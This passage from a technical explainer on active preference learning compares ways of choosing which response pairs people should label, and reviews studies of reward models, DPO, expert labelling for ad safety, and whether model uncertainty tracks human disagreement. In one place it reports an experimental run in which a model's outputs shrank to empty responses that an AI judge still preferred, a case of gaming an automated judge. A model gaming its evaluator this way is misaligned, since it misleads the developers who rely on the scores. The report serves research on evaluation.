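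Other designs summarise H differently. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the weights, while G-optimality minimises the largest variance among the predictions and leads to rules that select the pair with the highest leverage. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because G-optimality requires the developer to say in advance which predictions matter.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine margin and leverage by subtraction. They put a confidence interval around the estimated margin, running from θᵀz − w to θᵀz + w, where the width w is a multiple of √(zᵀH⁻¹z). If the interval excludes zero, the labels have settled which response people prefer. If it includes zero, the interval has to shrink by a certain amount before one end reaches zero. Zhao and Jun call that amount the remaining uncertainty:

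remaining uncertainty = w − |θᵀz|.

At each step, the greedy algorithm requests a label for the pair with the highest value. A wide interval isn't enough to get a pair selected if the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

### Four pairs compared

A small example shows how far apart these scores can be. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, one for how detailed a response is and one for how humorous it is. (Real embedding coordinates seldom have such clear meanings.) The estimated weights are θ = (1, 0), so the model rewards detail and gives humour no weight. The information from past labels is

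H = diag(100, 4), which means 100 for detail, 4 for humour and 0 elsewhere.

That is about what 500 labels on pairs with z = (1, 0) and 16 labels on pairs with z = (0, 1) would provide. The zero weight on humour is therefore little more than a guess. With a width of w = 2√(zᵀH⁻¹z), four candidate pairs have these scores:

| Pair | Margin | Leverage | Width | Remaining uncertainty | Fisher-weighted gain |
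|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.05, 0) | **0.05** | 0.000025 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.000006 |
| B = (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.0225 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.0034 |
| C = (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.2501 | 1.00 | **0.90** | **0.0624** |
| D = (2, 1) | 2.0 | **0.2900** | 1.08 | −0.92 | 0.0304 |

The bold numbers mark the pair that each rule would select. A has the smallest margin, and D has the highest leverage. C ranks first on both combined scores; its responses are almost equally detailed, but one is much funnier. No rule selects B, because one response clearly wins on detail, which the model has already learned to reward.

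C is a better choice than A because a label on C changes the model more. After one label on C, the weight on humour moves from 0 to about 0.11 if the funnier response wins, or to about −0.12 if it loses. After one label on A, the weight on detail changes by less than 0.0003 either way. The margin for D also depends partly on humour, but its large difference in detail makes the result fairly predictable, so the model usually learns less from a label on D than from one on C.

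The existing labels already show that A is nearly a tie. Its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.06, which corresponds to a probability between 51.0% and 51.5%. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, a hundred people who judged this pair would split almost evenly, and their answers would barely improve the reward model. A developer looking for questions that divide people might still want to examine A, but one trying to improve the reward model should get a label for C instead, even though people might all agree about it.

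But a small margin with low leverage is only weak evidence of a real dispute. The two responses in A have nearly the same embedding, so they may be near-copies that people choose between at random. The embedding might also not capture an important difference between them, as could happen with the two heater summaries, and such a pair would get scores like A's throughout the table.

The scale on which the confidence interval is measured also matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes InfoMax, a rule that selects the pair with the widest interval for the probability of winning. On that scale, the interval for C spans 46 percentage points and the interval for D only 24, because the sigmoid function flattens out at large margins. InfoMax, which uses only width, would therefore select C, whereas a rule based on the width of the margin's interval selects D.

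The choice of C doesn't depend much on setting the multiplier to 2. Remaining uncertainty ranks C first for any multiplier between about 0.1 and 49. Below that range, A comes first because the margin dominates, and above it, D comes first because leverage dominates. The theorem that Zhao and Jun rely on requires a much larger multiplier, about 8 for 1,000 distinct labelled pairs and a 5% chance of error. C still comes first at that value, but D's interval then includes zero too.

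The two combined scores can also disagree. The factor p(1 − p) makes the Fisher-weighted gain depend somewhat on where an interval lies, although Zhao and Jun describe D-optimal design as ignoring this. The effect is weak, as the factor falls only from 0.25 to 0.10 when the margin rises from 0 to 2. A fifth pair with z = (2, 1.5) would have a Fisher-weighted gain of 0.0633, slightly above C's. Its remaining uncertainty would be −0.45, so it would count as settled under Zhao and Jun's rule. The Fisher-weighted gain is meant for estimating θ well, while remaining uncertainty is meant for predicting every winner.

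### How many labels this can save

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one based on width alone. They construct a case where the goal is to identify the preferred response in each of d pairs. Each pair differs in a different coordinate, so a label on one gives no information about the others. The true margin is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε.

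After t labels on a pair, the width of its confidence interval is roughly proportional to 1/√t. Settling an easy pair therefore takes some fixed number of labels, and settling the last one takes on the order of 1/ε². A rule that always selects the widest interval gives every pair about the same number of labels, and has to continue until the hardest pair is settled. The total is of order

d/ε².

Remaining uncertainty becomes negative as soon as a pair is settled, so the algorithm stops asking about the easy ones. Its total is of order

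d + 1/ε².

With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

The saving is so large partly because of how the case is built. In a real pool, many pairs differ in similar ways, so a label on one helps with the rest and the rule based on width would waste less effort. Zhao and Jun have a more general result for a second algorithm, which plans its labels in rounds. If the margins are limited, the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of a lower bound for every reliable method. That factor is about 2.8 if no margin exceeds 3, but about 51 if margins can reach 6.

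Half of the 200 labels in the example go to a single pair on which people are split 52.5% to 47.5%. If ε were 0.01, that pair would take 10,000 of the 10,100 labels, only to establish which side of an almost even split is larger. Zhao and Jun exclude exact ties because no number of labels could settle one. The four-pair example can have a similar problem. If people are evenly divided over humour, its true weight is close to zero, and the algorithm may keep choosing pairs that differ only in humour long after it has settled everything else. Some of the labels meant for teaching the reward model would then go to a disagreement that more labels cannot resolve.

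The guarantee also assumes that the choice of which pairs to label doesn't depend on earlier answers, but active learning uses those answers to choose. The second algorithm therefore finishes by collecting fresh labels on all the pairs it selected. The greedy algorithm skips that step, so its confidence intervals are useful for ranking pairs, but their stated error rate is not guaranteed.

### Why a language model's embedding might be informative

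The formulas for leverage and remaining uncertainty assume that reward is a linear function of the embedding. A language model learns its embeddings mostly by predicting text, so human preference may not line up with a direction in them. Shen and colleagues conjecture that it roughly does, and suggest that their last-layer method works because the embeddings "are already close to linear features".

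*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear function of a model's internal state predicts the model's own preferences, with a correlation of about 0.6 as early as the second layer. Human preferences are harder to recover. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal states of a model with 2.6 billion parameters. It identified the response people preferred in about 61% of new pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and a nonlinear classifier reached about 65%. These figures replace the 84.5% and 95.2% in the first version of the paper.

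Some of the gap between 61% and 100% probably comes from noise in the labels, since Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at only 60–75%. Some may come from information that is missing from the embedding or hard to extract from it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that a reward model improved when it was also given the response's length, its toxicity score, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal.

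If a linear function of the embedding can't describe what people want, more labels don't help, as with the reward model that recorded only length. The confidence interval narrows around the best linear approximation, so a pair may appear certain even when the model predicts the wrong winner.

Using only the last layer leaves out uncertainty about the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models. Tracking uncertainty in every weight of a large model would make H too large, because H has a row and a column for each weight. It has about 17 million entries for a last layer with 4,096 weights, and would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a method that lets all the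 reward model's weights vary, but only along a small number of directions, which it finds from the path the weights took during initial training. The method then samples reward models from this smaller space and chooses queries by mutual information. Zhou and Biyik tested it on simulated control tasks, with much smaller networks than a language model.

### Which layer, and which model

Reward models usually read the final layer, but earlier layers can be more informative. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every embedding task tested, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often near the middle. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) recommends layers between 50% and 85% of the way through the model, because the last layers may be too specialised in predicting the next token.

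Models trained specifically to produce embeddings vary more. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) reports that one such model's scores changed by less than 0.8 points across layers 4 to 28, while another scored best at its final layer, by more than 2.5 points. The tests covered general tasks such as search, so they don't directly show which layer is best for choosing preference pairs.

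Every score depends on the layer the embeddings come from. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences* could predict the model's preferences from early layers, but the direction that worked there differed from the one that worked in later layers, and the direction became stable only from about layer 26. A developer who changes layers therefore has to re-estimate θ and recompute H. Two pairs that are neighbours at layer 10 may be far apart at layer 30.

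Training also changes the geometry of the embeddings. Rair and colleagues compared RoBERTa-Large before and after training it to detect offensive tweets. Training sorted the embeddings into regions with more uniform labels, but the improvement was smallest for tweets that annotators disagreed about. After this training, the embeddings depend more on the decision the model learned to make and keep less of the general similarities between texts.

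Developers can also take the embeddings from a separate model that they keep frozen. They then need to compute distances and densities only once, and earlier values of z stay valid when the reward model is retrained. Zhao and Jun use a frozen copy of Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller open models, and train only a linear layer on top, so the scores describe the linear layer's uncertainty. If the developer later trains all of a different, larger reward model, that model may already have learned a pair that has high leverage for the linear layer.

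The choice of outside model can change which score works best. Rauch and colleagues tested seven embedding models on ten text classification tasks and found no score that was best for all of them. Selecting examples with small margins, in the form they used, worked fairly well even with poor embeddings. BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and different from one another, benefited more from good embeddings. A small margin depends on only one useful direction in the embedding, while a score that rewards variety depends on distances in all the other directions.

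## Whether selection by embeddings trains better models

Researchers have compared selection scores with each other and with random selection to see which produces the best model. For reward models, scores that combine margin and leverage have done well. For language models trained directly on preferences, the evidence is mixed, and some of the best results come from unambiguous pairs.

In an encouraging early result from Tamkin and colleagues' 2022 paper on task ambiguity, pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty-based selection than with random selection. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. The pretrained models tended to pick examples that revealed the intended rule, such as a waterbird photographed on land, possibly because features like the background were easier to separate linearly in their embeddings. But such examples were rare in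 these classification tasks, so random selection was a weak baseline, as it was on Lewis and Gale's headlines.

### Reward models on top of a frozen language model

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods for selecting pairs of responses to train reward models, including small margins, large margins, mutual information and two versions of D-optimal selection. They took embeddings from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B), trained a small network on top to predict reward, and computed z from that network's last hidden layer. The prompts came from two datasets by the AI company Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, formed 20,000 candidate pairs and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them. They repeated the runs with five random seeds.

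To test the reward models, they generated 500 responses to each of 2,000 other prompts. They checked how closely each reward model's ranking matched that of a reference reward model, and how highly the reference model scored each reward model's top-ranked response. The two D-optimal versions did best and varied less between random seeds than the others. Both also improved when batches were smaller and retraining was more frequent. Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so frequent updates would add little to the time people would need to label a batch.

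All the methods worked better when pairs could combine responses to different prompts, and small-margin selection improved most. A likely reason is that two responses to the same prompt often tie because they are near-copies, like pair A in the four-pair example. Responses to different prompts can tie while having very different embeddings, so a label on them carries more information about θ.

The reference reward models also supplied every training label in this experiment. Zhao and Jun used recorded human choices instead. They hid the labels in Anthropic's data, revealed 50 per round for each method, and retrained the linear layer on top of Gemma 2 after each round. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, their remaining-uncertainty rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other rules. Small-margin selection lagged at first but finished close to the remaining-uncertainty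 rule. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled.

That pattern makes sense if the two parts of the score matter at different times. At first most directions have few labels, so spreading the labels out helps whatever the margins are. Once the labels cover the main directions, many of the remaining mistakes are on close pairs, so the margin matters more. Shen and colleagues didn't report the same stall, but they didn't test remaining uncertainty either, and their network learned new features at each retraining. Leverage was useful in both experiments, but neither establishes whether D-optimal selection is the best way to use it.

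Zhao and Jun then checked whether a more accurate reward model also picks better answers. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated eight responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had each reward model choose one, and scored the choices with two larger reward models. They reported the result as

relative improvement = 100 × (new rule − rival rule) / (rival rule − random response),

where each term is an average score. If a random response scores 10, the rival's choice 12 and the new rule's choice 12.2, the relative improvement is 10%, although the score itself rose by less than 2%. The results favoured remaining uncertainty over all five rivals at each of three labelling budgets. The advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

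A synthetic test by Zhao and Jun showed how small-margin selection can go wrong. The test used 100 pairs in 15 dimensions, 60 easy and 40 hard, and the hard pairs all shared one direction besides that of the true reward. Small-margin selection used most of its labels on the hard pairs and covered the other directions poorly, so it failed to settle many of the easy pairs. A pair counted as settled when its estimated margin exceeded its estimated uncertainty. The algorithm that plans its labels in rounds settled more pairs than any other method tested, but the test favoured it because it is designed to meet almost exactly that criterion.

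### Fine-tuning on clear contrasts

Many developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, with an implicit reward in place of θᵀφ:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a constant. A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

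*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared selection rules for both uses of preference data. For every prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each wrote a response. A set of small networks on a frozen language model predicted each response's reward and how uncertain that prediction was. A rule then picked two responses, and a language model judged which was better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used each dataset to fine-tune an 8B model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows gains over the base scores, which were 0.506 for the fine-tuned model (averaged over four benchmarks) and 0.290 for the reward model.

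| Rule | Pair it selects for each prompt | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain winner | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
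| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treated differences of at least 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward modelling as significant. By that standard, InfoMax, the rule that most directly selects for uncertainty, was significantly worse than random selection for fine-tuning and no better for reward modelling. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select for large gaps in quality, beat random selection on both.

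With those two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random pairs did. Reward models needed far more data. Training them on 40,000 selected pairs gave about the same score as training them on the complete dataset. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection in fine-tuning came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers. DRTS also did better on mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, by smaller margins.

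Two similarly strong answers probably make a poor training pair for DPO, because training lowers the probability of one good answer relative to the other based on a label that could easily have been reversed. When the rejected answer is much worse, the label is more reliable and the model learns to avoid real faults. Random selection did much better with two other training algorithms, IPO and SimPO, than with DPO, but only on large datasets.

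These results count against the premise that ambiguous examples gain most from human judgment, at least for DPO. But they don't imply that people should label the clearest pairs, because the best pairs to train on can differ from the best pairs to show to people. DeltaQwen, which counts the 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's, had the highest fine-tuning score without any annotation. If model size alone predicts the better response that well, a human label adds little, and most of the benefit comes from having the two contrasting responses in the training data.

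The rules in the table also solve a slightly different problem from that of the developer with 100,000 fixed pairs. They choose two responses for each prompt and send every prompt to the judge, whereas the developer has to leave out 95% of the pairs. Generating 30 responses per prompt takes a lot of computation, so the rules save labels but not necessarily computation.

### Google's few hundred expert labels

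The largest reported saving comes from ad safety, where the task is to decide whether an advertisement breaks a content policy. On August 7, 2025, Google Research (2025) published a post titled *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. The procedure works like this:

1. A language model that has seen the policy, and at most a few examples, labels a large pool of ads.
2. Software clusters the ads and finds places where a cluster labelled as violating overlaps with one labelled as harmless.
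3. Within each overlap, the software finds ads that lie close together but have opposite labels, and sends these pairs to experts.
4. Developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels and measure how well it agrees with them.
5. The updated model repeats the process until agreement stops improving.

The second and third steps use the labels of nearby examples, as the entropy score for neighbours does, but the labels come from the model. The method works only if the model gives different labels to enough examples that sit close together in the embedding space. In the regions that Rair and colleagues mapped, for example, the model's labels were nearly uniform, and a pool like that would contain few overlaps to search. If the model mislabels a whole cluster of ads, those ads would also stay out of the experts' queue.

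According to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), the process replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds. That is about a 200- to 400-fold reduction in the experiments; the 10,000-fold figure in the title is the upper end for Google's production systems. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55–65% more after training on the expert labels than after training on the crowd labels. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did about equally well with either set, so its only benefit was needing far fewer labels.

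The percentages refer to Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed share of matching labels and c is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when violations are rare. If experts flag 5% of ads and a model flags 5% at random, they agree on 90.5% of ads, but kappa is 0. A 60% improvement could mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.64, which would still leave the model well short of full agreement.

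The experiment can't show how much of this came from the selection, because Google changed who labelled the ads and which ads they labelled at the same time. Separating the two would take at least one more condition, in which experts label a few hundred ads chosen without the clustering. If experts apply the policy correctly and crowd workers share a misunderstanding of it, 400 expert labels could beat 100,000 crowd labels whichever ads the experts saw. thenote.app's summary of the same post indicates that Google used expert labels for evaluation as well as fine-tuning, so the models trained on crowd labels were also tested against a standard they hadn't been trained on.

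Random ads would be a weak comparison, because if one ad in a hundred breaks the policy, 400 of them would contain only about four violations. A fairer test would give experts 200 random ads that the first model had flagged and 200 that it had passed, which would correct much of the imbalance without using embeddings. If the clustered pairs still trained a better model, that would be evidence that selecting ads by their embeddings helps.

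### Where random selection keeps up

The main negative result comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which studied online DPO, in which the model in training writes new responses at each step and learns from labels on them. The active rule first chose the prompts on which the model's output had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. They tested it on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and three random seeds per setting.

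The win rate measures how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Active selection gave no consistent advantage. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six where the judge was a GPT-5 model. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on general instructions with GPT-5 models as judges, active selection produced win rates of 49% to 52%, about the same as no training.

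Active selection seemed to prevent some failures. Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which can fall sharply when a model learns to score well with a judge but loses other abilities. On harmlessness, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while active selection barely changed it. The spread between seeds was larger than the losses, which suggests that a few runs collapsed and the others were fine.

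Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence that active selection protects a model. On the general-instruction data, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under one judge with either method, and Llama-3.2-3B collapsed under a different judge only with active selection.

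The active rule also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of generating candidates, selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. If a GPU costs three dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. That is a lot compared with an AI label at under a cent, but not compared with a human label at one to ten dollars, provided the selection saves any labels. Embedding scores can cost even less when the responses already exist, because the model only has to read each one once.

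### Why the results differ

One reason is the score used to choose examples. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which uses output entropy and reward margin, not distances, densities or leverage. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested the method that rule is modelled on. It did worse than random selection with Llama-2 7B, though it did well with Gemma 2B. In the same experiments, a different score produced higher rewards than random selection across three models and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length.

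That score is a form of leverage that covers more of the network. It replaces the embedding difference z with g, the difference between the gradients of the implicit reward for the two responses. A gradient records how the reward would change if each weight changed slightly. The score is

√(gᵀV⁻¹g),

where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs already selected. Lin and colleagues computed gradients only for a small set of added weights, compressed them to 8,192 numbers and scaled them to equal length, because short responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise rank too high.

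They also suggest why selecting large margins stops working. Early in training, the model's reward estimates are poor, so many of its confident predictions are wrong and the labels correct them. Later, most of its confident predictions are right, and the labels usually just confirm them. Selecting large margins would therefore help with the painkiller pair early on, but as training continues, a developer would have to pay for more and more labels to find each remaining error.

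Differences in the candidate pool explain part of the conflict with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where choosing pairs with large predicted quality gaps worked very well. Its candidates came from 30 models of very different quality, so a large predicted gap usually reflected a real one. In online DPO, both responses come from the same model at the same stage of training. They may be about equally good, and even the largest implicit margin may reflect little more than quirks of the model's probabilities. In that case, random selection is hard to beat because all the available pairs are about equally useful.

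Oh and colleagues make the related argument that fresh responses from the current model are already so informative that careful selection adds little. But online training can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues also generated new responses in every round and still found a gain. They selected only 50 of 3,000 pairs per round, whereas Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps on batches of 64. Selection probably matters more when labels are very scarce, because with enough labels even random choice covers most of what the model needs.

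A stronger model seems able to make active selection either more or less useful. Tamkin and colleagues found that pretraining was what made active selection useful, presumably because a model needs good features to recognise an informative example. But a strong model may also need so little further training that almost any sample will do. Lin and colleagues observe that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data. Nobody in these experiments fine-tuned a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this trend continues in today's largest models.

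Zhao and Jun's experiment is the closest match for a developer with 100,000 fixed pairs and a reward model to train, because it used a fixed pool and human labels. Its results support combining margin with leverage. For DPO, no comparable evidence supports sending the most ambiguous pairs to people, and the developer should at least train a second model on random pairs for comparison before trusting a selection score.

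### Labels from models instead of people

Most of these experiments didn't involve any new human judgment. The table shows where the labels came from and how the researchers measured success.

| Study | Source of training labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reference reward models | The same reward models |
| Zhao and Jun, main test | Recorded human choices | Recorded human choices |
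| Zhao and Jun, best of eight | Recorded human choices | Two other reward models |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | A language model | Standard benchmarks |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward models trained on human choices | The same reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models or GPT-5 models | Model judges and seven benchmarks |
| Google Research | Human experts or crowd workers | Human experts |

Model labels allow experiments too large for human judges. Ranking 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, for example, means scoring a million responses. Model labels also let researchers repeat a comparison with several seeds and budgets. They are a reasonable way to test whether a selection algorithm works as designed.

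Experiments that use a reward model in place of human judges are a poor way to find out how useful ambiguous examples are. A reward model gives each response one score, so every pair has a definite winner unless the scores are equal. Suppose 55% of people prefer the first of two responses. One person's label matches the majority only 55% of the time, but a reward model that has learned the majority view can give the majority answer every time. Labels on close pairs are then much more reliable in the experiment than in practice, which makes any rule that selects pairs with small score differences look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probability, but the noise then follows the formula exactly, and real disagreement may not.

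Labels from a reward model may also make the embeddings look more useful than they are. The preferences to be learned are then already a simple function of the reward model's representations, and another language model's representations may well contain something similar. Human preferences need not have this form. Shen and colleagues' results show that D-optimal selection is good at recovering a reference model's preferences, but its advantage could shrink if the labels depended on things the embeddings leave out, such as whether a summary matches a specific page of a manual.

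Zhao and Jun's test uses recorded human labels, which avoid these problems. But like simulated annotators, recorded labels can't show how much longer people would need to judge the selected pairs. They also can't show whether people would disagree about a pair, because each pair has only one stored answer.

When the same model labels the training data and scores the result, its mistakes can look like progress. Oh and colleagues describe a Gemma-2B run in which the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge preferred them to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time. Anyone reading the output would have noticed the failure, but an experiment that reported only the win rate would have counted it as a success for whichever selection rule had produced the data.

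Evidence that models agree with people doesn't fully answer these objections, because it tends to come from easy cases. *LionGuard* (2024), which describes a moderation classifier for Singapore, compared labels from language models with labels from crowd workers. Where the workers and the models were each unanimous, their labels matched more than 90% of the time in every category. But the workers agreed unanimously on whether a text was unsafe for only 52.9% of texts. The paper leaves the accuracy of model labels on the contested texts to future work, and a router looking for ambiguity is supposed to send those texts to people.

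## Whether models hesitate where people disagree

A model's uncertainty can help developers find contested examples only if it tends to be higher on the examples people disagree about. On preference pairs, the margin of an ordinary reward model identifies the pairs people disagree about no better than chance. Disagreement among several language models is a more useful signal, at least for classifying texts, but it misses contested questions on which the models all favor the same answer.

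### What divides people

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual votes behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of both responses in each of 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

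A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with the most disagreement, so a reward model trained on that release isn't trained on them.

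The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
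| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs for causes (a kappa of about 0.6).

Most of the causes are matters of taste, which another label can't resolve. For example, when a user asked whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, some people preferred a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one. Underspecified prompts are a different problem because they have more than one reasonable reading. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. People disagree about responses with errors partly because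 the errors are hard to spot. MultiPref also contains a prompt similar to the dog question. A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other lists some.

### Reward models choose a winner anyway

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One of the HelpSteer2 models learned to predict helpfulness scores directly, using labels that combined all the annotators' votes. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 on average when people agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. The gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for the sharply divided ones, where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The gap was a little smaller when people disagreed than when they agreed on a winner,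 but a small gap was a better sign that people found the responses equally good than that they disagreed.

The researchers also tested directly whether a small margin identifies sharply divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

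The simplest selection score, −|θᵀz|, fails this test. A developer who sent people the pairs with the smallest margins would find no more pairs that sharply divide people than by choosing at random. The scores may fall slightly below 0.5 because pairs that people agree are ties also have small margins and fill the top of the ranking. Small margins could still be useful for training a reward model.

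Training on majority votes can't be the whole explanation, because the Bradley–Terry models did no better when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained them on every individual vote (0.44 and 0.49). Response length may be the reason. Annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses, although individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A reward model that has learned the average preference will predict a clear win for the longer response, even on pairs where people disagree because of length.

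*RewardUQ* (2026) states the standard method's assumption that each response has one fixed reward and that annotators' labels vary only through random noise, like tosses of a weighted coin. Any uncertainty about the reward then comes from having too little data. Under this assumption, two responses have equal rewards whether annotators are evenly split between strong opposing preferences or none of them has a preference.

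Language models used as judges also pick a winner about as often when people disagree as when they agree. With a standard judging prompt, a model named a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and in 76% of the pairs where they were sharply divided. When annotators disagreed over a response that complied and one that refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. An automatic labeller like this would give contested pairs labels that mostly reflect one side.

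*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Scores from language models, reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating less well on the responses that people disagreed about most. Some of that drop is expected, because these responses tend to have similar average ratings, which lowers any correlation. The drop also doesn't show that the models hesitated, since a model can match human ratings poorly and still be confident.

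### Image classifiers that all agree

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) ran a broader test on images, training eight classifiers from three families on two datasets. For CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labelled each of 10,000 small pictures as one of ten things, such as a cat or a truck. For FER+, up to ten people chose the emotion on each of 3,572 faces. Singh and Pakrashi sorted the images by whether the people were unanimous and whether the models were.

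| People | Models | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Divided | Unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Unanimous | Divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Divided | Divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They also correlated each model's uncertainty with the entropy of the human vote. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight models raised the correlations only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.57.

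The 50.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a single dissenter among 51 people makes an image count as divided. If every picture were clear and each person pressed the wrong button 2% of the time, 64% of the pictures would still have at least one dissenter, which is the share Singh and Pakrashi found. Most of the divided images in CIFAR-10H had very low vote entropy, and the models' majority choice was wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 pictures in that row. The FER+ figure is harder to explain by such mistakes. With ten people per face, the same error rate would divide only 18% of the images, but people divided on 72%.

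The table also shows that when the models disagreed about a face, people disagreed too in 88% of cases, compared with 72% for all faces. But the models disagreed on only 54% of the faces that divided people, and on only 22% of the CIFAR-10H pictures that did. A developer can therefore treat disagreement among models as some evidence that people will disagree, but shouldn't treat agreement as evidence that they won't. High confidence isn't much better evidence that people agree. On the half of FER+ where average confidence exceeded 0.95, the entropy of the human vote was still 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 over the whole test set.

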